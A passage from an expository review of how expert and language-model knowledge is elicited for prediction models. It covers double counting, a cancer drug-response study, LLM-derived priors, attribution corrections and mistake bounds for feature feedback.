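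Double counting usually makes predictions on new documents worse, so it is not an obvious explanation for the gain. It could explain the gain if the original model fit its training data too loosely, because counting the data twice would then have moved the weights in a useful direction. Testing a program that marked words using only the heatmap would have shown whether this happened.

### Removing what the machine showed

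Daee, Peltola and colleagues (2017), in *User Modelling for Avoiding Overfitting in Interactive Knowledge Elicitation for Prediction*, proposed a correction. They assume that a person who sees the machine's estimate combines it with her own knowledge by Bayes' theorem, as a perfectly rational person would. Dividing out the estimate then leaves what she knew beforehand:

odds from her own knowledge = odds of her answer / odds of the machine's estimate

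They tested this on Amazon reviews of kitchen products, where the model predicted the star rating from 824 words and two-word phrases. It was trained on 500 reviews and tested on 4,649. The analysis included 45 of the 48 participants, who were university students and researchers. Each used sliders to give the probability that a keyword was relevant, for up to 70 keywords. Participants judged only relevance, not whether a keyword raised or lowered the rating, so "disappointed" and "great" both counted as relevant. The sliders started at zero for 23 people and at the model's estimates for the other 22.

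The table applies the formula to the average answers of the 22 people who saw the machine's estimates. In the last column, 0.5 means these people added nothing.

| Keyword | Machine's estimate | Average answer | Result if the answer counts as independent | Inferred knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| best | 0.89 | 0.90 | 0.99 | 0.53 |
| recommend | 0.16 | 0.74 | 0.35 | 0.94 |
| heavy | 0.20 | 0.36 | 0.12 | 0.69 |
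| disappointed | 0.99 | 0.96 | 1.00 | 0.20 |

For "best", people agreed with the machine's estimate, and the formula correctly assigns their answers almost no new information. For "heavy", the formula counts an answer of 0.36 as mild support for the word because people had moved the slider up from 0.20, although 0.36 alone would look like evidence against it. For "disappointed", the formula oddly counts an answer of 0.96 as evidence against the word when the person was shown 0.99, though she most likely agrees with the machine. This does little harm, because combining that inferred evidence with the machine's estimate gives back her answer of 0.96.

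| Condition | Mean squared error on test reviews |
|---|---|
| No feedback | 1.835 |
| Feedback from people who saw no estimates | 1.749 |
| Feedback from people who saw estimates, uncorrected | 1.744 |
| The same feedback, corrected | 1.705 |

The correction improved the model for each of the 22 people. On average it helped more for the 12 who said they had taken the machine's estimates into account than for the 10 who said they mostly had not. One would expect this pattern if the correction removes double counting.

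Other results fit that explanation less well. The uncorrected errors of the two groups are almost equal, so showing people the machine's estimates did no measurable damage. The correction also does more than remove repetition. For each word, it replaces the machine's estimate with the person's answer, whereas the uncorrected method takes a kind of average of the two, in which a confident estimate can outweigh the person's answer. With the correction, "recommend" ends up at 0.74 instead of 0.35. Some of the gain may therefore come from letting people override the machine's estimates when they are wrong. Replacing those estimates with the answers of the 23 people who never saw them would be one way to test this, but Daee and colleagues report no such run.

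They also present a drop in correlation as a sign of success. Among people who saw the estimates, the average correlation between their answers and the estimates was 0.46, and the correction reduced it to −0.017. But the correlation was 0.33 even among people who saw no estimates. Two sources that both know something about the truth should agree to some extent, so a correlation of zero suggests that the correction also removed some knowledge.

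### Answers from people who saw no data

Another way to avoid double counting is to collect the answers first. Daee, Peltola and colleagues (2016), in *Knowledge Elicitation via Sequential Probabilistic Inference for High-Dimensional Prediction*, had ten university students and researchers label all 824 Amazon keywords as relevant, not relevant or uncertain. The team then drew 40 random sets of 100 training reviews. For each set, a program looked up one answer at a time, picking the word whose answer it estimated would change the model's predictions most.

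For all ten people, this order reduced the error faster than a random order. About 200 of the 824 answers captured most of what each person could contribute. The model assumed that the answers were right 70% of the time, but the researchers did not check this. They had used all the Amazon reviews to identify 39 words as relevant, and they compared this list with the words the program asked about. They could have used the same list to grade the ten people.

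The paper's most striking figures come from simulated experts. The researchers set aside 100 reviews for training and 1,000 for testing, and fitted a model to the remaining several thousand. The simulated expert called a word relevant if that model gave it a probability above 0.9, called it not relevant if the probability was below 0.1, and otherwise declined to answer. The researchers ran the simulation on the Amazon data and on Yelp restaurant reviews, and counted how many answers or extra reviews it took to reach a given error.

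| Data and target error | Answers chosen by the program | Answers in random order | Extra reviews chosen by a program | Extra reviews at random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yelp, 1.18 | 25 | 185 | 12 | 94 |
| Amazon, 1.95 | 43 | more than 200 | 43 | 44 |

On Yelp, 25 answers improved the model as much as 94 random reviews. That would be useful wherever new cases are expensive to collect, as with patients. But each answer summarized thousands of reviews, so the comparison measures the value of an expert who has, in effect, already seen the data. It doesn't show how close a person would come to that.

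Researchers have practical reasons to rely on simulated experts. Mikkola, Martin and colleagues (2021), in *Prior knowledge elicitation*, point out that a realistic test needs highly qualified people to work with an unfamiliar system, possibly for weeks or months, and enough of them to average out their differences. Micallef and colleagues could consider a movie ticket fair pay only because their task took half an hour.

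Newer work still starts with simulations. *A Mathematical Optimization Approach for Expert-Informed Bayesian Best Subset Selection* (Alexander and Mortveit, 2026) describes a method in which several experts each give the probability that a feature belongs in the model. The method treats the experts as independent and combines their answers into the probability that a majority would vote for the feature. If three experts each say 0.8, the combined probability is 0.90. But if all three got their 0.8 from the same chart, the method counts the same evidence more than once.

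Alexander and Mortveit have not yet published results, but they plan to test the method with simulated experts that make errors at set rates. For real data sets, they intend to derive the correct answers from the best model for the whole data set, including the test cases. The simulated experts' answers would then depend partly on the test cases, which could exaggerate the benefit of asking experts. Daee and colleagues avoided this by building their simulated experts from reviews in neither the training set nor the test set.

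## Cancer researchers marking mutations that predict drug response

*Improving drug sensitivity predictions in precision medicine through active expert knowledge elicitation* (Sundin, Peltola and colleagues, 2017) presents a model that allows for mistakes by the expert. It treats each answer as a noisy measurement of the truth and has a parameter, π, for the probability that the expert is right. The citation model could not overrule a mark with the wrong sign.

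The researchers wanted to predict how strongly a patient's cancer cells respond to a drug. They had bone marrow samples from 51 patients with multiple myeloma, a blood cancer, and laboratory measurements of how each sample responded to 12 targeted drugs. Each sample had 3,032 features: 3,025 mutations and seven cytogenetic markers (large changes in the chromosomes). With about 60 features per patient, the data alone aren't enough to determine which features matter.

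*Regression with n→1 by Expert Knowledge Elicitation* (Soare, Ammad-ud-din and Kaski, 2016), an earlier paper by members of the same group, simulated an idealised expert who could state a feature's exact weight, which replaced the model's estimate. No oncologist can do that for a mutation, so Sundin and colleagues asked real specialists only whether a feature matters and in which direction.

### Mostly "I don't know"

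The specialists were a senior researcher and a doctoral candidate. They filled in a form from memory, covering 161 mutations with known links to cancer and the seven cytogenetic markers. With 168 features and 12 drugs, the form had 2,016 drug-feature pairs. Both specialists said that an answer about one drug holds for every drug with the same kind of target. The 12 drugs fall into four such groups, so the form contained 672 separate questions.

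| Answer | Senior researcher | Doctoral candidate |
|---|---|---|
| Relevant, raises the response | 192 | 47 |
| Relevant, lowers the response | 14 | 34 |
| Relevant, direction unknown | 26 | 372 |
| Not relevant | 13 | 0 |
| I don't know | 1,771 | 1,563 |

The senior researcher said "I don't know" for 88% of the pairs and the doctoral candidate for 78%, although the form covered only features with some known role in cancer. When they did answer, the senior researcher gave a direction in 206 of 245 answers and the doctoral candidate in 81 of 453. Sundin and colleagues do not report how often the two agreed.

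The model ignores every "I don't know", which may waste information. A myeloma specialist would probably have heard of a mutation that strongly affected a common drug, so not knowing is mild evidence that the effect is small or absent. The two specialists gave only 13 explicit answers of "not relevant" between them, so the model learned almost nothing from them about which features to drop.

### How much an answer counts

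For each drug, the model predicts the response with a weighted sum of the features. The weights have a "spike-and-slab" prior:

with probability ρ: w ~ N(0, τ²)

with probability 1 − ρ: w = 0

The normal distribution in the first line is the slab, and the point at zero is the spike. A feature is relevant if its weight comes from the slab. The prior mean of ρ is 1/3.

An expert who judges a relevant feature calls it relevant with probability π. If the feature is irrelevant, she wrongly calls it relevant with probability 1 − π. By Bayes' theorem, the answer "relevant" therefore changes the odds as follows:

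odds after the answer = odds before × π / (1 − π)

A prior probability of 1/3 corresponds to odds of 0.5. If π = 0.9, an answer of "relevant" multiplies these odds by 9, giving 4.5, or a probability of 0.82. An answer of "not relevant" divides the odds by 9.

| Probability that the expert is right (π) | After "relevant" | After "not relevant" |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.82 | 0.05 |
| 0.6 | 0.43 | 0.25 |
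| 0.5 | 0.33 | 0.33 |

At π = 0.5 the expert might as well be tossing a coin, and her answers change nothing.

Directional feedback works the same way. The slab is symmetric, so before feedback a relevant feature is equally likely to have a positive or a negative weight. If the expert says "positive" and π is 0.9, the probability of a positive weight rises from 0.5 to 0.9. A negative weight keeps a probability of 0.1, so the model can still infer one if the data strongly support it.

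The model gives π, the probability that an expert's answer is correct, a Beta(9, 1) prior. This prior has a mean of 0.9 and represents roughly the confidence one might have in somebody after seeing nine right answers and one wrong one. The model estimates a separate π for each drug, together with the weights. If the measured responses to a drug contradict several of the expert's answers, π falls for that drug and her other answers about it have less influence. But data from 51 patients rarely contradict an answer clearly, and the senior researcher gave only about 20 substantive answers per drug, so the estimates of π probably stayed close to 0.9.

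The assumed accuracy therefore matters a great deal. If an expert is right only 60% of the time but the model is set to 90%, about 43 of every 100 features she calls relevant will be relevant, while the model's estimate is 82.

The model also assumes that the expert's mistakes are independent. If she has a wrong theory about one biological pathway, she may be wrong about all its genes, and the model will treat her answers about them as independent evidence.

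### What the answers achieved

Sundin and colleagues left out one patient at a time, trained the model on the other 50 and predicted the left-out patient's responses. They measured the mean squared error, with responses scaled to a variance of 1, and the concordance index, the share of patient pairs that the model puts in the right order. Random guessing gives a concordance index of 0.50.

| Model | Concordance index | Mean squared error |
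|---|---|---|
| Average of the training patients | 0.50 | 1.06 |
| No feedback | 0.61 | 0.93 |
| Doctoral candidate, relevance only | 0.62 | 0.93 |
| Doctoral candidate, all answers | 0.63 | 0.92 |
| Senior researcher, relevance only | 0.62 | 0.93 |
| Senior researcher, all answers | 0.65 | 0.86 |

The senior researcher's answers reduced the error by 8%. The team resampled the patients many times and estimated a 95% probability that the reduction was not due to chance. This estimate accounts for chance in which patients were included in the study, but not in which experts were included.

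According to the paper's drug-by-drug figures, its claim that predictions improved for all 12 drugs is true only if one picks the better of the two experts for each drug. The senior researcher's answers lowered the error for nine drugs, left it unchanged for one and raised it for two, including idelalisib (from 1.12 to 1.25). The doctoral candidate's answers lowered the error for eight drugs and raised it for four.

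Averaging the errors within each group of drugs reveals a pattern:

| Target of the drugs | Number of drugs | No feedback | Doctoral candidate | Senior researcher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MEK1/2 | 3 | 0.81 | 0.85 | 0.70 |
| Glucocorticoid receptor | 2 | 0.96 | 0.91 | 0.96 |
| PI3K/mTOR | 6 | 0.99 | 0.97 | 0.91 |
| BCL-2 | 1 | 0.95 | 0.83 | 0.88 |

The senior researcher's answers helped with all three MEK drugs, while the doctoral candidate's hurt with all three. With the glucocorticoids, the doctoral candidate's answers helped and the senior researcher's did not. Perhaps each knew some pathways better than others. But each answer applied to a whole group of drugs, so one good or bad judgement about MEK affected three results, and the 12 drugs provide much less evidence than 12 independent tests would.

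### Why the directions did most of the work

In the "relevance only" runs, the model treated every "raises" or "lowers" answer as just "relevant". The number of answers stayed the same, but the entire reduction in error from the senior researcher's answers disappeared.

The model's structure explains why. Feedback that a feature is relevant makes a non-zero weight more likely, but the expected weight is still zero because positive and negative values balance out. The model has to learn the sign from the training data, and 50 patients are often too few. If the expert also says "positive", with π = 0.9, the expected weight of a relevant feature is about 0.64τ before training. This fits Dawes's view that the sign of a weight matters more than its size.

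It is less clear that the senior researcher's knowledge of particular mutations produced the gain, because 192 of the 206 directions were positive. If mutations in cancer genes generally went with a stronger drug response in these patients, marking any 206 pairs as positive would also have improved the model. None of the comparisons tested this by shuffling the answers among the 168 features, which would have kept the number of positives the same while removing any information specific to each feature.

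Both specialists had also seen the data before. Sundin and colleagues told them to answer from general knowledge, but people can't reliably set aside what they have seen. If an expert remembered that patients with a certain mutation responded well, her answer repeated the training data. It may also have repeated the test data, because every patient was the test case once. Such a leak, which the citation experiment avoided, would make the feedback look more useful than it was.

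### The journal version

A year later, the team published a revised study, *Improving genomics-based predictions for precision medicine through active elicitation of expert knowledge* (Sundin, Peltola and colleagues, 2018), in the journal *Bioinformatics*. The myeloma data now had 44 samples and 2,942 features. The feedback again came from a senior researcher and a doctoral candidate, so the team had not yet run the wider study it promised in the first version, with experts new to the data. The team also placed more trust in the feedback, using a prior for π with a mean of 0.95. *Human-In-The-Loop Machine Learning for health*, a seminar talk by Martinelli (2023), reproduces the study's main results.

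The gains were much smaller than in the first version. Without feedback, the error was 1.050, compared with 1.079 for predicting the average. The doctoral candidate's answers reduced it to 1.040 and the senior researcher's to 1.025, a 2.4% reduction compared with 8% before. Too much changed between the versions to say why the gains shrank. The senior researcher's answers still almost doubled the share of variation explained, from 2.7% to 5.0%, but 5% is a weak basis for prescribing a drug.

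Martinelli also notes that the error did not fall steadily as the model received more answers, and that the model treated the experts' answers as correct 19 times out of 20. If the experts were right less often than that, the model would have given their mistakes too much weight, and some answers would have made its predictions worse. This plausibly explains why the error did not fall steadily, but nobody has tested it.

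The journal version added a second data set with a simulated expert. The task was to predict the levels of four blood lipids from 3,107 genetic variants, with 1,000 people for training and 2,918 for testing. The simulated expert's answers were based on a meta-analysis of 24,925 people. It labeled a variant relevant if the p-value for its association was below 2.3 × 10⁻⁹ and irrelevant if the p-value was above 0.9, and otherwise gave no answer. Using all the answers raised the share of variation explained from 1.8% to 3.2%.

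Relevance feedback alone raised it to 2.8%, so directional feedback contributed far less here than in the myeloma data. Part of the reason may be that data from 1,000 people are enough to estimate the sign of an effect once the model has been told which features are relevant. The simulated expert's relevance answers were probably also more accurate than any specialist's. If the first explanation is right, directional feedback is most useful when there are very few patients.

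### Choosing questions by information gain

Going through 2,016 pairs to get 245 substantive answers is a poor use of a specialist's time. Sundin and colleagues replayed the stored answers in different orders to test whether a program could pick better questions.

Their main method extends the one Daee and colleagues used for the Amazon keywords. The program asks the expert about the pair whose answer should change the predictions most. For each remaining pair, it calculates how likely each possible answer is, given what the model has learned so far. It then estimates how far each answer would shift the predictions, using the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far apart two probability distributions are. For two bell curves with a variance of 1, the divergence is half the squared distance between their means. The average divergence over the possible answers, weighted by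 how likely each one is, is the expected information gain.

Suppose that for pair A, the answer "relevant" has a probability of 0.4 and would shift a prediction by 0.5, while "not relevant" would shift it by 0.1. The gain from each answer is half the squared shift, so the expected gain is 0.4 × 0.125 + 0.6 × 0.005 = 0.053. For pair B, "relevant" would shift the prediction by 0.6 but has a probability of only 0.1, and "not relevant" would shift it by 0.05. The expected gain is 0.1 × 0.18 + 0.9 × 0.00125, or about 0.019, so the program asks about A.

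This calculation assumes that the expert will have an answer, but the experts had none for most pairs. The first version therefore also tested a user model, similar to the one in the citation experiment, that learns which questions the expert can answer. The model describes each pair with 133 numbers, which encode details such as whether the mutated gene is the drug's target and which biological pathways the gene belongs to. With these descriptions, it found 42% of the pairs the senior researcher could answer questions about and 46% of those the doctoral candidate could. With descriptions based on the patients' data, it found 27% and 23%.

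The journal version replaced the user model with a targeted method, which considers only the patient who needs a prediction. How much an answer about a mutation matters may vary widely from patient to patient.

| Version and goal | Method | Questions to the senior researcher | Questions to the doctoral candidate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2017, half the final improvement | Information gain | 496 | 43 |
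| | User model | 191 | 562 |
| | Random order | 1,139 | 1,228 |
| 2018, 80% of the final improvement | Information gain | 1,871 | 35 |
| | Targeted information gain | 230 | 81 |
| | Random order | 1,362 | 1,619 |

The abstract of the journal version reports that targeted questions cut the workload to about 11%, the average of 17% for the senior researcher and 5% for the doctoral candidate. The targeted method clearly beat random order for both, but the other results are erratic. To reach the goal, the ordinary information-gain method needed more questions than random order with the senior researcher in 2018, and far fewer with the doctoral candidate. The doctoral candidate's full set of answers lowered the error by only 0.010, so "80% of the improvement" is a change of 0.008, which a few answers can produce by chance and later ones can reverse. The 230 questions apply to only one patient,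 and the next patient would need a partly different list.

### Estimating π instead of assuming it

A better way to set π is to check the expert's answers against patients whose data neither she nor the model has seen. Directional answers are the easiest to check. The researcher estimates the sign of each effect from the held-out patients and counts how often the expert agrees. The estimated signs are themselves sometimes wrong, however. If they are right with probability q, the expected agreement, a, is

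a = π × q + (1 − π) × (1 − q)

and solving for π gives

π = (a + q − 1) / (2q − 1)

If the expert agrees with 70% of the estimated signs and q, the share of those signs that are correct, is 0.8, then her accuracy π is 0.5 / 0.6, or about 0.83. The raw 70% would understate it. The researcher can approximate q from the estimates and their standard errors. An estimate two standard errors from zero has the right sign about 98% of the time, and one that is half a standard error from zero has the right sign about 69% of the time.

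The method needs a fair amount of data. With 100 independent answers, the standard error of π is about 0.08 when q = 0.8 but about 0.25 when q = 0.6, which is too large to distinguish an excellent expert from random guessing. The formula also requires the expert's mistakes to be unrelated to chance patterns in the held-out data, so it can't be used with experts who have already seen those patients.

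Relevance answers are harder to grade because no sample can prove that an effect is exactly zero. They also need two error rates instead of one. The doctoral candidate called 453 pairs relevant and none irrelevant. Suppose an expert like her marks 30% of the relevant features and 15% of the irrelevant ones as relevant. A "relevant" answer should then double the odds that a feature is relevant, moving a prior of 1/3 to 1/2. With π = 0.9, the model instead multiplies the odds by nine.

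Another approach is to mix in questions whose answers the researcher already knows. Mikkola and colleagues recommend these "seed variables", which come from a method by the risk analyst Roger Cooke, when an expert's knowledge may be vague. In the 2020 study *A Comparison of Prior Elicitation Aggregation using the Classical Method and SHELF*, three experts on motor neurone disease answered ten seed questions along with questions about five unknown quantities for a clinical trial. For mutations, well-established markers of drug response could serve as seed questions, as long as they aren't so famous that everyone gets them right. Ten questions give only a rough estimate of an expert's accuracy, though. If every accuracy was equally plausible beforehand, an expert who gets nine out of ten yes-or-no questions right has a 95% probability of having a true accuracy between 0.59 and 0.98.

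A researcher who cares only about predictions can skip the grading and try several values of π. Within each set of 50 training patients, she would leave out one patient at a time, find the value that best predicts the left-out patients, and then use that value to predict the 51st. If 0.5 predicts best, the model does better without the expert, though that does not prove the expert wrong.

### Language models in place of specialists

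If specialists are expensive and usually answer "I don't know", a language model is an appealing substitute. In *AutoElicit*, Capstick, Krishnan and Barnaghi (2024) asked language models for a best guess and a standard deviation for each weight in a linear model. They worded the question 100 ways and combined the answers into one prior.

They tested this on a synthetic task and five clinical ones. One clinical data set was private, so the language models could not have memorised it. It contained 371 labelled days from 78 people with dementia, and the task was to detect urinary tract infections from sensors in their homes. Priors from all three language models (GPT-3.5-turbo, GPT-4-turbo and a version of DeepSeek-R1) gave higher accuracy than an uninformative prior at every training size. The model reached peak accuracy after about 15 labels, which in the real study would have been 220 days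 sooner.

Capstick and colleagues then added expert knowledge, in plain words, about whether each of three features rises or falls with the outcome, for example that people with an infection use the bathroom more. This improved accuracy only slightly, because GPT-3.5-turbo had already given all three features the right sign. The main comparison was with a prior that contained no knowledge, so the gains do not show how language models compare with specialists.

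Few studies directly compare language models with people. *Had enough of experts?* (Selby et al., 2024) compares language models' priors with those from a published exercise with human experts, but only qualitatively. *HapBO* (2026) introduces a method for finding the best experimental settings in as few trials as possible, and compares three sources of prior knowledge on one specialised data set. The language model alone brought no improvement. Adding one informative sentence from a person cut the number of trials needed by more than half, and so did a prior based only on human knowledge. However, this "human" prior came from earlier experimental data, so it drew on much more than an expert's memory.

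In *Large Language Model-Derived Priors Can Improve Bayesian Survival Analyses*, Evans, Felland and colleagues (2025) obtained priors for a brain cancer study from ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok. A radiation oncologist judged the priors sensible, and all three sets led to nearly the same estimates. The researchers remark that three human experts would be unlikely to agree so closely.

But language models also share their mistakes, as Zou and Liu found in *When Do LLM-Elicited Priors Help?* (2026). The errors in their proposed weights correlated at 0.92 to 0.99 across repeated answers, rewordings and models from different companies. Averaging 20 answers was no more accurate than taking one. Much of the shared error arose because the language models described each feature's effect on its own, while a regression weight describes the effect with the other features held fixed.

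Zou and Liu also compared the language model's prior with the best standard method that uses no outside knowledge, a tougher baseline than an uninformative prior. With 20 training cases, the language model's prior reduced the error by 1.7% to 7.4% on six of 18 external problems, raised it by 8.8% to 57% on four, and made little difference on the other eight.

The study measured the accuracy of the language model's weights, but not the accuracy of the two myeloma specialists. On each of the first six external problems, between 50% and 88% of the model's weights had the right sign. On three problems built from formulas in physics and economics, the model gave every real effect the right sign and every irrelevant feature a weight of exactly zero, but got the sizes of the effects wrong. Since the accuracy of a single source can range from chance to nearly perfect across problems, a fixed π of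 0.9 would be far too high for some of them.

The language models' stated confidence didn't help distinguish these cases. Their 95% intervals contained anywhere from 10% to 100% of the true weights. It worked better to use the training data to set how strongly the weights were pulled toward the proposed values. On an air-quality problem, the language model's prior raised the error by 17.5% when used as given, and by 4.3% when its strength was set from the data.

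## Simulated experts, proofs about wrong feedback, and people who correct a model's attributions

The two myeloma specialists gave at most a direction for each feature, but Michiels and colleagues designed a method for an expert who can give an exact score for every feature of a single case. The expert sees the model's prediction and attributions and replaces any score she considers wrong. The researchers then retrain the model on extra data that encode her corrections. CAIPI, an earlier method that Teso and Kersting published in 2019, only lets the expert indicate that a feature should not count at all.

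### Turning a corrected score into training data

An occlusion score is the drop in a model's output when one feature is set to its baseline. If the correct output for a case is y and the expert says feature i should have a score of Ri*, then the output with feature i at its baseline should be y − Ri*. The researchers add this altered case to the training data with that label. Because the method changes only the data, it works with any type of model.

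For example, suppose a house sold for $300,000 and an expert says its large garden accounts for $40,000 of that, compared with an average garden. The new training example is the same house with an average garden and a price of $260,000. If she says the garden should not affect the price, the new example keeps the price of $300,000. CAIPI can add only this second kind of example. Any error in her score becomes an equal error in the label. If the large garden is worth only $20,000, the new label is $20,000 too low.

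Shapley values are harder to enforce, because each one averages a feature's effect over every order in which the features can be switched on from their baselines. M features can be on or off in 2^M combinations, but the expert supplies only M scores, and many different models fit those scores. Michiels and colleagues choose among these models by assuming that a feature adds the same amount whichever other features are on. If several features return to baseline together, the new label is y minus the sum of their scores.

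This assumption can turn correct scores into false training examples. For the earlier function f = a × b, with a = 1, b = 2 and a baseline of zero, each feature has a correct occlusion score of 2 and a correct Shapley value of 1.

| Altered case | True output | Label from the occlusion scores | Label from the Shapley values |
|---|---|---|---|
| a = 0, b = 2 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| a = 1, b = 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
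| a = 0, b = 0 | 0 | not used | 0 |

The expert made no mistake, but two of the three labels from her Shapley values are wrong. This probably explains why the Shapley version did worse than occlusion in the experiments with non-linear models, although it still did better than training on labels alone.

### A simulated expert who is never wrong

In the first experiment, a known linear rule with five random weights produced both the labels and the correct scores. The model's error fell to zero after a single fully corrected case. A linear model with five weights and a constant has six unknowns, and the case plus its five altered versions supply six equations.

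The comparison model learned from labels alone and received the same case repeated, so it had as many rows of data but much less information. Six ordinary labelled cases would also have determined the six unknowns. The method therefore needs fewer labelled cases, but Michiels and colleagues acknowledge that correcting scores might take the expert longer than labelling more cases.

They also used simulated answers for the Boston Housing data, which describe real homes. They trained a forest of ten decision trees on the whole data set and treated its predictions as the true prices and its attributions as the correct ones. An untrained forest of the same kind then learned from these answers. The method also worked when a small neural network learned from the forest's answers, so the expert and the model don't need to have the same form. Across all the experiments, full corrections raised sample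 efficiency by more than 50%, so the model needed at least a third fewer cases to do equally well.

Michiels and colleagues assume that a correct model exists, that the expert partly knows it, and that she can express what she knows as scores. They concede that several correct models may exist when some features are redundant. But in these experiments the simulated expert was the correct model, so the expert's knowledge was complete.

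Some studies of image classifiers have deliberately corrupted the masks, but none of these runs deliberately corrupted the corrections. The comparison with CAIPI is the closest to such a test. In the linear experiment, CAIPI treated the least important feature of each case as irrelevant. Each mistake was small, but they all pushed weights towards zero, and the model's error rose beyond the chart's range. When the researchers gave that one feature its correct score instead, the error quickly fell to zero.

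### Women and children first

In the last experiment, Michiels and colleagues supplied the corrections themselves. The task was to predict who survived the sinking of the Titanic from a passenger's class, sex, age and number of siblings aboard. They are not experts on the subject, but they knew the phrase "women and children first" and wrote a procedure that turned it into occlusion scores. The baseline was a 28-year-old man in second class with no siblings aboard.

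Even someone who knows the rule perfectly can get occlusion scores wrong. Suppose that all women and children survived and all men died. For a boy of five, age gets a score of 1, because he would have died at 28. A girl of five would have survived as a boy of five or as a woman of 28, so her sex and age both get a score of 0. Many people would say that both counted in her favour and give each a 1, which would add two false examples, in which a boy of five and a woman of 28 died. To give accurate scores, an expert has to imagine each altered case separately.

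The rough corrections improved the model's accuracy over training on labels alone and worked better than CAIPI with the same rule. Michiels and colleagues see this as support for the hypothesis that domain experts can supply sufficiently correct attributions. The support is weak because no domain expert took part and the labels were a forest's predictions instead of the passengers' actual fates. The phrase is also famous partly because of the Titanic, so the researchers already knew something about the outcome they were predicting. Still, the experiment shows that a crude rule can help a model that has seen very few cases.

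### Naming the difference between two cases

Theorists have studied wrong answers more systematically, but for a less demanding form of feedback. In discriminative feature feedback, which Dasgupta, Dey and colleagues introduced in *Learning from discriminative feature feedback* (2018), the expert only has to name a difference between two cases. A program predicts the label of a new case and shows an earlier case with that label as the reason. If the prediction is wrong, the expert gives the correct label and a yes-or-no feature that is true of the new case and false of the earlier one.

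The theory assumes that the teacher mentally sorts cases into groups, such as land mammals or bony fish, and that all members of a group have the same label. The feature she names must be true of every member of the new case's group and false of every member of the earlier case's group. It does not have to separate all fish from all mammals.

Here is a small example with three groups: land mammals, marine mammals and fish. The program starts with one labelled animal, a horse.

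| New animal | Prediction and reason | Teacher's correction | Rules afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seahorse | Mammal, like the horse | Fish, because it lives in water | Lives in water: fish. Otherwise: mammal |
| Cow | Mammal, like the horse | None | Unchanged |
| Dolphin | Fish, like the seahorse | Mammal, because it has no gills | Lives in water and has gills: fish. Otherwise: mammal |
| Tuna | Fish, like the seahorse | None | Unchanged |
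| Whale | Mammal, like the horse | None | Unchanged |

The program makes two mistakes. Dasgupta and colleagues proved that with m groups and a perfect teacher, it makes at most m² mistakes, which is nine here. Each mistake either creates a rule or adds a condition to one. Each group gets at most one rule, and each added condition permanently excludes at least one other group, so there are at most m rules with at most m conditions each.

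This bound does not depend on the number of available features, which can even be infinite. Bar Oz, Lechner and Sabato (2025), in *Discriminative Feature Feedback with General Teacher Classes*, give an extreme example in which a single feature out of infinitely many determines the label. The teacher names that feature after the program's first mistake, and the program makes no more mistakes. If the program received only labels, an adversary who picks the cases could make it err in every round.

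In *Learning from discriminative feature feedback* (2018), Dasgupta and colleagues tried their algorithm on a data set of 101 animals, where it made 14 mistakes before it classified them all correctly. A program played the teacher and picked a separating feature at random, so the run is not evidence about human teachers. The final rules contained 14 conditions, one from each correction. This illustrates a complaint from one of the paper's NIPS reviewers that the protocol seems to shift the whole effort of building the model to the user.

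### What a wrong answer costs

Suppose the teacher instead explains that the dolphin is longer than a metre. This is true of the dolphin and false of the seahorse, but it does not separate marine mammals from fish. The rule becomes "if it lives in water and is at most a metre long, it is a fish". The program then classifies the tuna as a mammal, and the teacher's correction creates a second rule, "if it lives in water, it is a fish", which makes the program classify the whale as a fish. Everything the teacher said was true, but one poor answer caused two further mistakes.

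*Robust Learning from Discriminative Feature Feedback* (Dasgupta and Sabato, 2020) calls such cases exceptions. They include wrong labels, misleading features and animals such as the platypus that do not fit any simple rule. The original algorithm can handle an exception if it is given its own group, but the other groups must then split so that a single feature still separates each of them from the new one. Each exception can therefore add as many groups as there are features. With ten groups and 1,000 features, one exception could raise the bound on mistakes from 100 to about a million.

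Dasgupta and Sabato therefore changed the algorithm to add a condition to a rule only after enough cases have supported that condition, and to delete rules that receive too many conflicting corrections. *Improved Robust Algorithms for Learning with Discriminative Feature Feedback* (Sabato, 2022) gives a simpler method with a better guarantee. Its algorithm deletes any rule that reaches m conditions, because a sound rule never needs more than m − 1.

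The table gives the guarantees for m groups and k exceptions when an adversary chooses the cases and their order. In the first row, s is the largest number of exceptions that can produce the same misleading feature for the same rule. The numbers are for the worst case, s = k.

| Source | Maximum number of mistakes | m = 10, k = 0 | m = 10, k = 10 | m = 10, k = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dasgupta and Sabato | (m + k)((s + 1)(m − 1) + k + 2) | 110 | 2,220 | 111,210 |
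| Sabato | m(m − 1) + mk | 90 | 190 | 1,090 |
| Sabato, if every group has its own label (expected number) | 2m(m − 1) + 6k | 180 | 240 | 780 |

In the second row, each exception causes at most m mistakes. In the third, each causes at most six, because a unique label lets the algorithm identify which rule to repair.

In the stochastic setting, cases arrive at random and a share ε of them are exceptions. The guarantee in the second row then limits the long-run mistake rate to m × ε. With ten groups (m = 10), a teacher who breaks the protocol in 2% of cases could cause mistakes in up to 20% of cases. At 10%, the error rate that Sundin and colleagues assumed for their cancer specialists, the limit reaches 100% and guarantees nothing. The 2020 algorithm has a limit of roughly m² × ε, which with ten groups reaches about 100% when only 1% of cases are exceptions.

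Sabato also proved that the mistake rate can fall to ε, the best possible rate. But the algorithm that achieves this is too slow to be practical, and the number of cases it needs grows with m⁴/α³, where α is the permitted distance from ε. For ten groups and α = 0.05, that is 80 million cases, before constants and logarithmic factors.

Bar Oz and colleagues extended the theory beyond groups. Let d be the most mistakes the best algorithm can make with a perfect teacher. If that algorithm makes d + 1 mistakes, the teacher must have made at least one exception to the protocol, so the program can discard everything and start again. With k exceptions, it restarts at most k times and makes at most k(d + 1) + d mistakes. For k = 10 and d = 10, the limit is 120.

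They also constructed problems in which no algorithm can guarantee fewer than (k + 1)d − k − 2 mistakes, or 98 in this example. In these problems, d answers about the same earlier case together reveal the correct rule, but fewer reveal nothing, so the program can't tell early on that it is collecting worthless answers. When a program learns from labels alone, each wrong label adds only about one mistake in the long run. Feature feedback can therefore do far more damage than labels if the teacher is unreliable, although it can be far more informative if she is reliable. The group-based problems tolerate errors better than the constructed ones, and nobody yet knows which properties of a problem determine how well it tolerates them.

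These bounds all describe the worst case, and a real teacher's mistakes are unlikely to come in the most harmful order. A 10% error rate therefore might not ruin a model, though the proofs don't guarantee that it won't.

### Football fans who flagged wrong scores

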